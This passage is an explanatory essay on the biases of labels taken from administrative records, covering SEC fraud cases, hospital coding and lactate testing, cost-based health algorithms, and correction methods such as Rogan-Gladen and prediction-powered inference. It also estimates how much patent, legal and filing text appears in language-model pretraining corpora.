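Models trained to detect accounting fraud need examples of it, and researchers usually take them from the SEC's enforcement cases. A company counts as fraudulent if the SEC took action against it over its accounts and as honest if it did not. The label is therefore another administrative record. It depends on what the company did, but also on whether the SEC learned of it and whether its staff thought they could win the case.

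Dechow, Richardson and Tuna used 48 such cases to check their method of spotting unusual accruals. In 2020 Bao and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on SEC cases, using 28 figures taken directly from companies' accounts. They reported an AUC of about 0.73 on later years, compared with 0.67 for an older statistical model.

The accountant Stephen Walker published a critique the following year. A single fraud often lasts several years. If some of those years are in the training data and others are in the test data, a flexible model can score well by recognizing the company, without learning anything about fraud. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this, but Walker found that they had treated such cases inconsistently, and that much of the model's advantage depended on this inconsistency. Bao and colleagues later published a correction.

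Even a perfectly clean test would check the model against SEC cases, not fraud itself. How much this matters depends on how many frauds nobody catches. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that number using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors and the press examined these companies closely, so any frauds they had already begun were more likely to come out.

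Let d be the share of frauds that come to light in normal times, and D the share that came to light among Andersen's former clients. If both groups of companies had been equally likely to commit fraud, then

d / D = detected frauds per company in normal times / detected frauds per former Andersen client

D is at most 1, so d is at most this ratio. Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in any year. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, the true share of frauds that come to light would be higher than a third.

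By those figures, 100 of every 1,000 large companies are committing fraud and about 33 of them will be found out. A developer who labels the other 967 companies as honest would mislabel 67 frauds. The labels would have a sensitivity of 33%, about the same as the codes for sepsis in American hospitals. Labels from the SEC alone would miss more, because some frauds come to light through lawsuits or the press without an SEC case.

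Training on such labels pushes the model to give low scores to companies whose frauds resemble those that regulators miss. That may suit a lawyer who wants to know whom the SEC will pursue next, but it is a serious flaw for an investor, who can still lose money on undetected frauds. The method that ranked hospitals by their Medicare bills avoids part of this problem because it did not learn from past cases.

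### Companies that write for machines

Companies know that investors now use software to read their filings. In research first circulated in 2020, Cao, Jiang and colleagues used download patterns to estimate how many of each company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily.

Companies also changed their wording. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and many investors' programs began to count them. After that, companies with many machine readers used fewer words from the list. They did not cut back to the same extent on negative words from an older, general-purpose list, so it is unlikely that their business had simply improved.

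A program that counted the listed words would have rated these companies' reports as increasingly cheerful. The model had become part of the companies' reason for choosing their words, just as nurses might change what they record if they learned which entries raise a patient's warning score. Retraining on newer filings would help only until companies worked out what the new program measured.

### Testing language models on accounts

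Researchers have begun to test whether large language models can analyze company accounts as a human analyst would. The results can be hard to interpret because a model asked to predict a company's 2019 profits from its 2018 accounts may be repeating 2019 results that appeared in its training data.

In 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev tried to rule out the possibility that a model was remembering companies' results. They gave GPT-4 balance sheets and income statements without company names, replaced the years with neutral labels, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. They reported that it was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for human analysts. It could almost never name the company when asked, and it did about as well on results published after its training data ended.

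Hiding names may not be enough when the input is text. In 2025 Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models could recall the exact values of many economic and financial figures from before the end of their training data. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a given date did not prevent this, and the models were good at identifying the company in a passage even after the researchers had masked its name. These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because a table of standardized figures contains fewer clues than a transcript of an investor call, but they suggest that each kind of input needs its own check.

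A more reliable control is to train a model only on text that existed before the events it has to predict. He, Lv and colleagues built such models in 2025 and used them to predict the next day's share returns from news. The models performed about as well as a much larger one without that restriction, which suggests that memory added little in that task.

Even if a model has not memorized the results, its correct predictions may reflect how companies report earnings rather than how they perform. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict reported earnings, and Burgstahler and Dichev had found that companies report suspiciously few small decreases in earnings. A model could therefore do better than chance by learning that companies close to last year's figure usually find a way to exceed it. This shortcut would be less useful if the model had to predict later cash receipts, which Ball and Nikolaev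 predicted from earnings.

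## Whether the activity can be recovered from its records

A model that predicts cash receipts instead of reported earnings is closer to predicting the business itself, but this is possible only because companies record cash separately. Medical records often contain no such second measurement. Shahin and colleagues prove that, when only the records are available, neither a better statistical method nor data from more hospitals is enough by itself to separate illness from record-keeping. They also work out what extra information would be enough.

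### Tests that nobody ordered

The main example is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. A hospital's data might show lactate levels of 4.2 and 1.1 for two patients and nothing for two others, because nobody ordered the test for them. The untested patients also have some level of lactate in their blood, but there is no result to recover because nobody drew a specimen.

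Most software needs a number in every field, so when a patient has no lactate result, analysts often enter a marker such as −1. The lactate column then records both the result and whether a doctor ordered the test. If doctors mostly order lactate when they suspect sepsis, a model can learn from the −1 that the doctor was not worried. It could predict deaths this way even if the measured levels were useless. An analyst who measured how much "lactate" contributed to the predictions would then attribute the predictive value of the doctor's judgment to the blood test.

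Because of this, partial information decomposition does not work here. These methods divide the information two inputs give about an outcome into shared and separate parts. Shahin and colleagues prove that once the marker is in the data, the standard versions always assign the ordering decision no contribution of its own, because the lactate column already contains it. Other ways of handling the missing values also fail. If the analyst keeps only tested patients, all of them have an order, so she has no patients without one to compare them with. If she estimates the missing values, what the data show about ordering depends on how she estimated them.

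Even without a marker, an analyst cannot tell from the records how well lactate would have predicted deaths among untested patients. Suppose a hospital tests 400 of its 1,000 patients, and 60 of the other 600 die. Nearly all of those 60 may have had high lactate while almost none of the 540 survivors did, in which case the test would have predicted the deaths very well. Or high lactate may have been equally common in both groups, in which case the test would have been useless. The hospital's records would be identical in both cases. It is hard to defend the assumption that untested patients resemble tested ones of the same age with the same diagnoses, because doctors order lactate when they suspect it is high. A larger dataset would not solve the problem, because it would still lack lactate results for the untested patients.

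### Comparing hospitals

The other strategy assumes that biology is the same everywhere but hospitals' habits differ, so a pattern that holds at many hospitals should be biological. For example, a researcher could give patients at each hospital a risk score and check whether those with the same score die at the same rate everywhere.

The table lists the assumptions behind both parts of the argument.

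| Assumption | Role | Can the records check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of patient has some chance of getting the test and some chance of not getting it | Limit on recovering test results | Partly |
| A test that nobody performed has no recorded value | Limit on recovering test results | True by definition |
| Patients with the same illness have the same outcomes at every hospital | Shared biology, the claim under test | No |
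| Among patients with the same illness at the same hospital, neither the score nor the decision to test predicts the outcome | Needed for the comparison | No |
| Patients with the same score have the same mix of illness at every hospital | Needed for the comparison | No |
| Some hospitals have sicker patients than others | Can make the comparison misleading | Indirectly |
| The score leaves out some information about the illness | Can make the comparison misleading | No |

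If shared biology and the two assumptions needed for the comparison all hold, patients with the same score will die at the same rate everywhere. If their death rates reliably differ, at least one of the three is false, but the difference doesn't show which one.

The assumption about the decision to test is doubtful in many hospitals. A high lactate result may lead a doctor to give fluids sooner, so testing could change who survives. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would need to change in such cases.

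### Two explanations for the same deaths

They illustrate the problem with two invented hospitals. At hospital A, 30% of patients have sepsis, and at hospital B, 70% do. At both hospitals, a model flags 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. Sepsis kills 80% of the patients who have it at each hospital, and 20% of the other patients die. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, the numbers are as follows.

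| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 | 510 |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 67.65% | 77.27% |

Death rates among flagged patients differ by 9.6 percentage points between the hospitals, even though the disease and the model's accuracy are the same at both. They differ because 95% of flagged patients at hospital B have sepsis, compared with 79% at hospital A. The gap is also 9.6 points among patients without a flag.

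Suppose instead that the flag identifies the severely ill perfectly, and that hospital B gives them worse care. If 67.65% of these patients die at A and 77.27% at B, with a similar difference for everyone else, the records will contain the same flags and deaths as before. But moving a severely ill patient from A to B would now raise her risk of death by 9.6 percentage points, whereas under the first explanation it would make no difference.

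With about 340 flagged patients at each hospital, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With records from millions more patients, the researcher could measure the gap more precisely but would be no closer to choosing between the explanations.

Matching death rates wouldn't establish shared biology either. Suppose severe illness comes in two equally common forms, and hospital B treats one form better than hospital A and the other worse by the same amount. The death rates could match even though patients with the same form have different outcomes at the two hospitals. Shahin and colleagues point out that such exact cancellation would be unusual, so matching rates across many pairs of hospitals would be some evidence of shared biology, though not proof.

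The result is so strong partly because it rests on few assumptions about the hidden illness. An analyst who assumes an error rate for the flag can learn more. In this example, if the flag is wrong for 2% of patients, whether or not they have sepsis, a different mix of patients could explain a gap of at most 2.9 points. At 5% the limit is 7.5 points, and at 10% it is 16. Shared biology could explain the 9.6-point gap only if the flag were wrong at least 6.3% of the time. If a chart review found an error rate of 2%, the researcher would have good reason to look for differences in care.

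### Measurements that restore the answer

The first difficulty disappears if hospitals test everyone, because whether a patient is tested no longer depends on a doctor's suspicion. Many hospitals already run basic blood panels for nearly every inpatient, and UK Biobank took blood from all its volunteers.

Even if hospitals test everyone, one may have sicker patients, so testing alone does not explain a gap between them. Shahin and colleagues prove that if either of two further conditions holds, one can tell from the records whether patients with the same illness have the same outcomes.

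One solution is a test that captures everything about the illness that affects the outcome and works the same way at every hospital. Researchers could then compare patients with identical results. In the example, a perfect sepsis test would show that 30% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B have sepsis, and that 80% of patients with sepsis die at each hospital.

The other condition allows for two imperfect tests. Both hospitals must give both tests to everyone, each test must be equally accurate at the two hospitals, and the tests' errors must be unrelated to each other and to who dies. This leaves six unknowns: the share of sick patients at each hospital, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Each patient has one of four combinations of results. Their shares add up to 100%, so each hospital supplies three independent numbers. The six numbers from the two hospitals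 are enough to solve for the unknowns and then for the death rates. The hospitals must also have different shares of sick patients, which is the difference that made the original comparison misleading. If the shares were equal, the second hospital would just repeat the first one's three numbers.

These conditions are hard to meet. The two-test method treats illness as either present or absent, and two blood tests could easily both be wrong for the same reason, for example if a patient had received enough fluid to dilute her blood. The records cannot show whether that happened often, but laboratory scientists may know.

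A hospital could also order lactate tests for a random sample of patients to learn about people whom doctors would not have tested. Shahin and colleagues recommend looking for changes in who gets tested, including new guidelines that reach different wards at different times, although their proofs do not cover such changes.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

A developer can sometimes avoid much of the problem by choosing a better target from existing records. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

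The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the next year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

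The algorithm predicted costs accurately. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and more accurate cost predictions would have reproduced this difference more closely. Possible reasons for the difference include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

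The researchers then trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs but with different targets. The next table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
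| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the cost forecast less accurate, which matters if the program's main purpose is to save money.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the target with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

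That figure probably overstates how much of the problem they solved, because the count of chronic conditions also comes from medical records. If a Black patient's diabetes has gone undiagnosed, it does not add to the excess, and a model trained to predict recorded conditions may miss it. The researchers also looked beyond diagnosis codes and found that, at the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and worse results on tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. These measurements confirm that the original algorithm was biased, but they do not show how much bias remained after the change.

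### Correcting the recorded rate

When no better target is available, researchers can estimate how often the recorded one is wrong and adjust for it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

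This is the earlier formula for the recorded rate, solved for the true one. The false-positive rate e has become 1 − specificity.

Suppose 10% of patients have a code for kidney disease, and a chart review finds a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is

(0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.57 = 12.3%

Now suppose the hospital hires more coders. Sensitivity rises to 0.85 and specificity falls to 0.95, but the patients are no sicker than before. The recorded rate becomes

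0.123 × 0.85 + 0.877 × 0.05 = 14.8%

A researcher who still uses the old chart review would calculate

(0.148 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.57 = 20.7%

The disease has not changed, but the corrected rate has risen by more than 8 points and the uncorrected rate by less than 5, so using the outdated correction here is worse than using none. Coding changes this large do happen, as with the kidney failure codes in Boston.

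The formula sometimes produces an impossible result, which shows the researcher that the error rates do not fit her data. For example, if only 2% of patients had the code, a specificity of 0.97 would produce a negative true rate. But 20.7% is a believable rate of kidney disease, so nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

The correction is also less certain when researchers have checked only a few people. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

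If coders miss more disease in some groups of patients than in others, a correction for coding errors needs separate error rates for each group. Otherwise it can produce a false difference between two hospitals or hide a real one. Even with the right error rates, the correction can only show how many patients have the disease and can't identify them.

### Which charts to check

Chart review is expensive, so researchers review only a sample. If they read only the charts of patients with a code, they can learn how many codes are wrong but not how many cases the codes miss. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) recommends reading every chart that the code or algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. This suits rare diseases, where the flagged group is small.

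The results then need weighting. In the earlier table of 1,000 pneumonia admissions, 120 patients had a kidney injury code and 880 did not. Reviewers who read all 120 coded charts would find 100 true cases, and if they read a tenth of the other charts, they would find about 10 more. Each of those 10 represents ten cases among the uncoded admissions, so the codes identified 100 of about 200 cases, a sensitivity of about 50%. Pooling the counts without weighting would give 100 of 110, or 91%.

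Many existing sets of reviewed charts are not random samples. Researchers may have picked patients with unusually full records, or only those who agreed to join a study. In simulations, *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) found that corrections based on such samples were biased unless they also accounted for how patients had entered the sample. Accounting for this made little difference in the study's real data, so the risk of bias depends on which patients the reviewers chose.

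### Combining model labels with checked ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of labels from a model with a small number that people have checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for many kinds of estimates, but the simplest is an average:

estimate = average model label − average error of the model in the checked sample

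The error for each admission is the model's label minus the true one. Suppose a model reads the records of 100,000 admissions and labels 15% as kidney injury. Reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 other admissions from the same hospitals. In that sample, the model labels 160 admissions as kidney injury, 50 of them wrongly, and misses 10 others, so the true number is 120. The model overstates the rate in the sample by 4 percentage points, and subtracting this from 15% gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

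| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 15% | ±0.2 points |
| Checked charts only | 12% | ±2.0 points |
| Both combined | 11% | ±1.5 points |

The model's labels alone give a very precise estimate that is probably wrong, because its margin of error does not account for the model's mistakes. Combining the labels with the charts gives a more precise estimate than the charts alone, because the model's errors vary less from patient to patient than the disease does. Matching that precision with charts alone would take nearly 1,800 charts.

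The better the model, the fewer checked labels a researcher needs. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured how many it would take to reach a conclusion on questions from several fields. The method reduced the number from 799 to 316 for a question about proteins, but only from 6,653 to 5,569 for one about health insurance. In every application they tried, treating the model's labels as true gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

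A biased model does not bias the combined estimate, because the checked sample measures the bias and the formula subtracts it. A poor model saves little work, though, and in the original version it could make the estimate less precise than one based on the checked labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) largely fixes this by calculating how much weight to give the model's labels, which can be zero.

The basic method requires the checked and unchecked patients to come from the same population. Charts from 2005 could not correct labels from 2013 if coding had changed. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model must not have been trained on the data used for the estimate. If it had been trained on the checked charts, it would make fewer errors on them than on new ones, and the correction would be too small.

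*Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (Xie, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to studies where the records may be wrong about both a cause and its effect. The researchers studied 1,026 patients taking immune checkpoint inhibitors. These cancer drugs can make the immune system attack healthy tissue, and the researchers wanted to know whether this side effect was more common in people who already had an autoimmune disease.

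According to labels that an algorithm extracted from the records, the side effect was 1.53 times as common, with a confidence interval of 1.12 to 2.09. A full chart review put the ratio at 0.93, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.29, which is no evidence of an increase. The algorithm may have sometimes misclassified signs of the old disease as a new side effect, which would create a link between them. A researcher who had only the algorithm's labels would have reported a statistically significant increase in risk that probably does not exist.

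Xie and colleagues then hid some of the chart-review results and applied their method to the rest. The method's estimates stayed close to those of the full review and were more precise than estimates from the remaining reviewed charts alone. The researchers warn that the confidence intervals may be unreliable when very few charts are available.

These methods correct averages and associations, but not the model's prediction for any one patient. They also share the limits of chart review, so finding illnesses that nobody noticed requires new measurements.

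### Testing a trained model

A developer can test how much an existing model depends on the recording process. The easiest way is to remove the inputs that describe what staff did, such as the times of orders, the number of tests, drug orders and markers for missing results, then retrain the model. If accuracy hardly changes, the model can predict about as well without those inputs. The original model may still have used them, because the remaining inputs may contain the same information. A large drop is also ambiguous, because a drug order can reflect a real illness as well as a doctor's suspicion.

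Removing these inputs is difficult because a lactate level of 1.1 still shows that somebody ordered the test, even after the developer deletes the order. For a stricter check, the developer could keep only data that the hospital collects from every patient, such as age, routine vital signs and standard blood panels.

A second test scores only the predictions that a model makes before professionals act. The first Epic sepsis model failed this test at Michigan, and the second model largely passed it in the study by Wong and colleagues. The result can depend on how the tester defines the disease. When Dutta and colleagues excluded scores that came after blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, the second model's AUC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others.

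The tester has to decide what counts as the first action. The record gives a time for an antibiotic order, but a nurse may have phoned a doctor an hour earlier without writing it down. For a fraud detector, the cut-off could be the first press report or the first letter from a regulator. In both fields, the test leaves out cases that professionals never find.

The most informative test would compare a model's predictions with checked outcomes under different payment rules. The published evaluations of ReClaim and Comet did not include such a test. A simple version would measure kidney function in traditional Medicare patients and private-plan patients with the same predicted risk of kidney disease. If fewer of the private-plan patients had the disease, the extra coding in private plans might have raised their predicted risk. But this comparison could mislead. As the example of the two hospitals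 shows, patients with the same predicted risk can differ in how often they are ill simply because one group is sicker overall.

Following the same patients through a rule change would avoid most of that difficulty. Suppose Medicare starts paying private plans more for a kidney disease code. Before the change, researchers draw random samples of patients in private plans and in traditional Medicare and measure their kidney function. A year later, they repeat the measurements and run the unchanged model on the updated records. The traditional Medicare patients show how much change to expect from a year of aging and illness without the new payment. If scores rise by 3 points more in the private plans while kidney function changes equally in both groups, the new payment, not kidney disease, caused the extra 3 points.

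## How much pretraining text was written for filing or reporting

Insurance claims and company accounts are all administrative records, but the text used to train a large language model is much more mixed. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words and may include patents, recipes, court opinions and arguments about football. Whether language models share the problems of models trained on medical codes depends partly on how much of this text people wrote for filing or reporting.

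### A test for administrative text

Text counts as an administrative record if its author wrote it mainly to obtain payment, meet a rule or report to someone with power over the author. A company's annual report counts because the law requires it, and a patent application counts because an examiner can refuse it.

The test is why a document was written, so government documents can pass or fail. A regulation fails because it is itself the rule and the people who wrote it have power over its readers. A transcript of a parliamentary debate also fails, but an agency's report to the parliament that funds it passes.

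Texts that were not written for filing or reporting are unreliable for different reasons. A blog post about a holiday leaves out most of the holiday, but the writer did not owe anyone a report. A seller may exaggerate on a product page to make a sale, but readers are free to ignore it. In an invoice, by contrast, the seller claims payment for something already supplied.

Research papers have mixed purposes. Scientists write them to inform colleagues, but also because universities and funders judge them by what they publish.

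### Patents and court opinions in early corpora

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned snapshot of the web from April 2019 with 156 billion tokens. Google's patent search supplied more text than any other site, and another patent site was in the top ten. But C4 draws on millions of sites, so Google's patent site made up only about 0.5% of the tokens, according to a 2023 Washington Post analysis.

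Many of the patents in C4 also differed from the original filings. Up to a tenth or slightly more were machine translations of patents from offices that require a language other than English. Software had extracted the text of some older patents from scanned pages, a process that can misspell or drop words.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 sources instead of relying on the web alone. Court opinions made up 6.1% of the dataset, and the background sections of US patents made up 3.7%. These sections describe the technical problem for a general reader and leave out the claims, which define what the patent protects. Another 0.3% came from summaries of research grants awarded by the US National Institutes of Health. These summaries are clearly administrative, and they are selective because the collection has no rejected applications. Research papers and their abstracts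 made up much more of the dataset, about 27%.

### Token counts in newer corpora

Some newer corpora contain only public-domain or openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 30 such sources in *The Common Pile v0.1* and trained models called Comma on a weighted mix of them. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens in many languages. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) uses almost entirely legal and government sources. The table groups the figures for these three corpora by type of document.

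| Billions of tokens | Comma mix | Common Corpus | KL3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and patent office documents | 41.3 | 200.5 | 81.6 |
| Court opinions | 19.4 | 36.4 | 16.7 |
| Court filings and dockets | none listed | included above | 78.6 |
| Laws and regulations | 7.6 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| Company filings | none listed | 19.5 | 975.3 |
| Other government documents | 16.7 | 85.6 | 117.2 |
| Whole corpus | 999 | 1,999 | 1,348 |

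These categories account for 8.5% of the Comma mix, 20% of Common Corpus and all of KL3M. The comparison is rough, since each project splits text into tokens differently and the Comma figures count repeated text more than once. Much of the total, including the laws and regulations, was not written for filing or reporting. The patent figure for Common Corpus is uncertain because Langlais and colleagues describe those documents as actions by the patent office from 2019 to 2022, which may be examiners' letters rather than patents.

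Open corpora probably contain more of this text than most models are trained on. Developers who avoid copyrighted text end up with a lot of government text, because US federal documents are free of copyright and most web pages are not. The same happens in languages with less open text. Legal and legislative documents make up 24% of the 20 billion tokens used to train *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model. Most of the newly collected text in the *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), built for a Dutch model, came from government, research, archival and judicial bodies, and it includes more than 750,000 court rulings.

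In the dataset, 72% of the tokens come from filings that companies submit to the SEC about themselves. Bommarito and colleagues consider government documents an advantage because experts have often reviewed them, which is a fair point about a food safety guide but less so about these filings.

### What the open web contains

Most general-purpose models learn mainly from web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model trained on an openly published mix of about six trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses this mix, reports that it is 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code and 3% mathematics. The mix behind *OPEN-1B* (2026) is about 80% web text. Neither breakdown lists patents, court opinions or company filings as a separate source, but the web pages may include some.

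In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to sort 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats. They also measured how each format's share changes when developers keep only the pages that an automatic quality filter rates highly. The table shows some of the formats and two widely used filters.

| Share of tokens | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
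|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Organizations' news and "about" pages | 5.1% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

Legal notices, such as privacy policies and terms of service, are the only format that is mostly administrative. Before filtering, product pages and organizations' pages about themselves contain nearly 30 times as much text as legal notices, so promotional text makes up much more of the web than administrative text.

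The true administrative share is probably higher than 0.6%, because patents, court opinions and company filings have no format of their own and must be scattered among the others. The figure is also imprecise. The small model learned its labels from a larger one and agreed with it on 92% of pages where the larger model was confident, but on only about 80% in the worst format. Errors of that size could greatly change the estimate for such a rare format, though they matter little for blogs.

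Both filters cut legal notices by more than half and increase academic writing. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that a filter for educational value may also give a low score to careful legal analysis. They labeled more than three billion documents by type and, separately, by commercial bias, which would help researchers tell administrative text from promotional text. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) applies Wettig and colleagues' formats to 24 trillion tokens. Researchers would still need to read a sample to find out why people wrote the documents.

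### Why a share of tokens is not a share of influence

The leading laboratories do not publish their training mixtures. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of the training text for the most widely used models is administrative.

Even a source's published share of a dataset is a poor measure of how much it affects the model. Patents made up 36% of the Common Pile's text after cleaning. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source alone, tested these models on standard benchmarks, and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. They used only a quarter of the patent text but repeated most of the research papers six times. Patents fell to 4% of the training mix, and the largest collection of papers rose from 10% to 27%.

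Another version was trained mostly on patents for the first third of its training. Patents made up about 24% of its tokens overall, nearly six times the usual share. Its average benchmark score was 53.5, compared with 53.8 for a similar model trained on the normal mix throughout. Either the extra patents had little effect or the later text offset it. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense and coding, so they would not show whether the model had learned the habits of patent writers.

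The share of legal text can also change during training, which complicates the count. In *ModernELECTRA* (2026), legal text is 1.3% of the first stage of training but 13.3% of the last, because the developers wanted long documents and used contracts. It is about 2% of training overall.

Some corpora also contain text that no person wrote. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on about 20 trillion tokens, including a large amount of synthetic web text. If a model rewrites a company's annual report as questions and answers, the new text has a different purpose but may keep the report's omissions.

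### Patents and the inventions they describe

For a patent, the X in R = f(X, P, I) is the invention, P is the patent office's rules, and I is the value of stopping others from using the invention. Applicants want claims broad enough to cover a competitor's variations, but not so broad that they cover something that already exists. An inventor who has built a stool with three oak legs might therefore claim "a seat supported by a plurality of elongate members", which is accurate but gives very little detail about the stool. Kandpal and colleagues note that patents differ greatly from ordinary language in their wording and repetition.

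A patent may also describe work that nobody has done. US rules allow applicants to include predicted experiments, known as prophetic examples, as long as they don't present them as completed. Janet Freilich, a law professor, estimated in 2019 that at least 17% of the experiments in US chemistry and biology patents were prophetic. Often the only sign is that they are written in the present tense instead of the past.

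A patent also does not show whether anyone uses the invention. Giuri and colleagues' 2007 survey of European inventors found that about 36% of patents were neither used nor licensed, and that owners held around half of these to block competitors.

Patent text also changes during examination, because applicants often narrow their claims to satisfy the examiner. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022) collects applications as inventors first submitted them, while a corpus of granted patents contains the text after any such changes.

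### Court opinions and the disputes that settle

Judges write opinions to explain their decisions, and the opinion is part of the decision, so opinions show fairly directly how courts reason. They are a much worse guide to disputes in general, because most disputes end without an opinion. Eisenberg and Lanvers estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the civil cases they studied in two US federal districts had settled.

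The missing cases differ systematically from the recorded ones. In 1984 Priest and Klein argued that people tend to settle when both sides can predict the result, which leaves the courts with the uncertain cases. Suppose 1,000 tenants demand their deposits back. In 700 cases the landlord is clearly wrong and pays, and in 200 the tenant is clearly wrong and gives up. The other 100 go to court, where tenants win 50. Someone who read only the court opinions would think tenants get their deposits back half the time, when 75% of them do.

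Court opinions can also include claims that nobody has proven. When a US court decides whether to dismiss a case early, it assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The opinion may then recount them in detail, even though a trial could later show they were false.

### Research papers and failed attempts

Papers leave out much of the research that did not work. In 2014 Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced 221 social science experiments that had all run through the same US program, so they knew about the unpublished ones too. Researchers had not written up nearly two-thirds of the experiments that found no effect, so even a corpus that covered every journal would lack them.

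Text written for a regulator can be more complete than text written for colleagues. In a 2008 study, Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before companies can sell it. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials in its files (51%) positive, but 94% of the trials published in journals appeared positive. The agency required companies to register their trials in advance, so they could not simply leave the failures out of its files. The study is a good reason not to assume that administrative records are unreliable.

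### Copied text in clinical notes

Clinical notes are partly administrative, because doctors write them for billing as well as for care. Much of their text is not new. In a 2022 study of 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Steinkamp and colleagues found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33% in notes written in 2015 to 54% in those written in 2020. In a 2017 study of hospital progress notes in San Francisco, Wang, Khanna and Najafi found that staff had typed only 18% of the text. They had copied 46%, and the software had imported the other 36% from elsewhere in the record.

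Copying makes it hard to tell when something was true. If a doctor writes on Monday that a patient is short of breath and colleagues copy the sentence into each day's note through Friday, the chart contains five reports of breathlessness based on one observation. The usual ways of removing duplicates may not help. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, treated two documents as duplicates only if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences, so two notes with half their text in common would both stay in the corpus.

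Privacy rules keep most clinical notes out of public corpora, so they matter mainly for models that hospitals and universities train themselves. The University of Florida, for example, trained its 2022 model GatorTron on roughly 90 billion words, more than 82 billion of which came from clinical notes.

### Proofs and programs

The argument of a mathematical proof is on the page, so anyone with the training can check each step without having observed some other event. A program is similar because it is the thing that runs. An employer who pays a programmer to write it is buying the program itself, not an account of it. An insurance claim, by contrast, is worth money only because of something that happened elsewhere.

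Proofs and programs mostly leave out the work that led to them. A mathematician may spend a year on approaches that fail, then publish six pages that mention none of them. A finished program rarely shows which designs its programmers rejected. A corpus of proofs and programs therefore contains excellent examples of finished work but far fewer examples of how people arrived at it.

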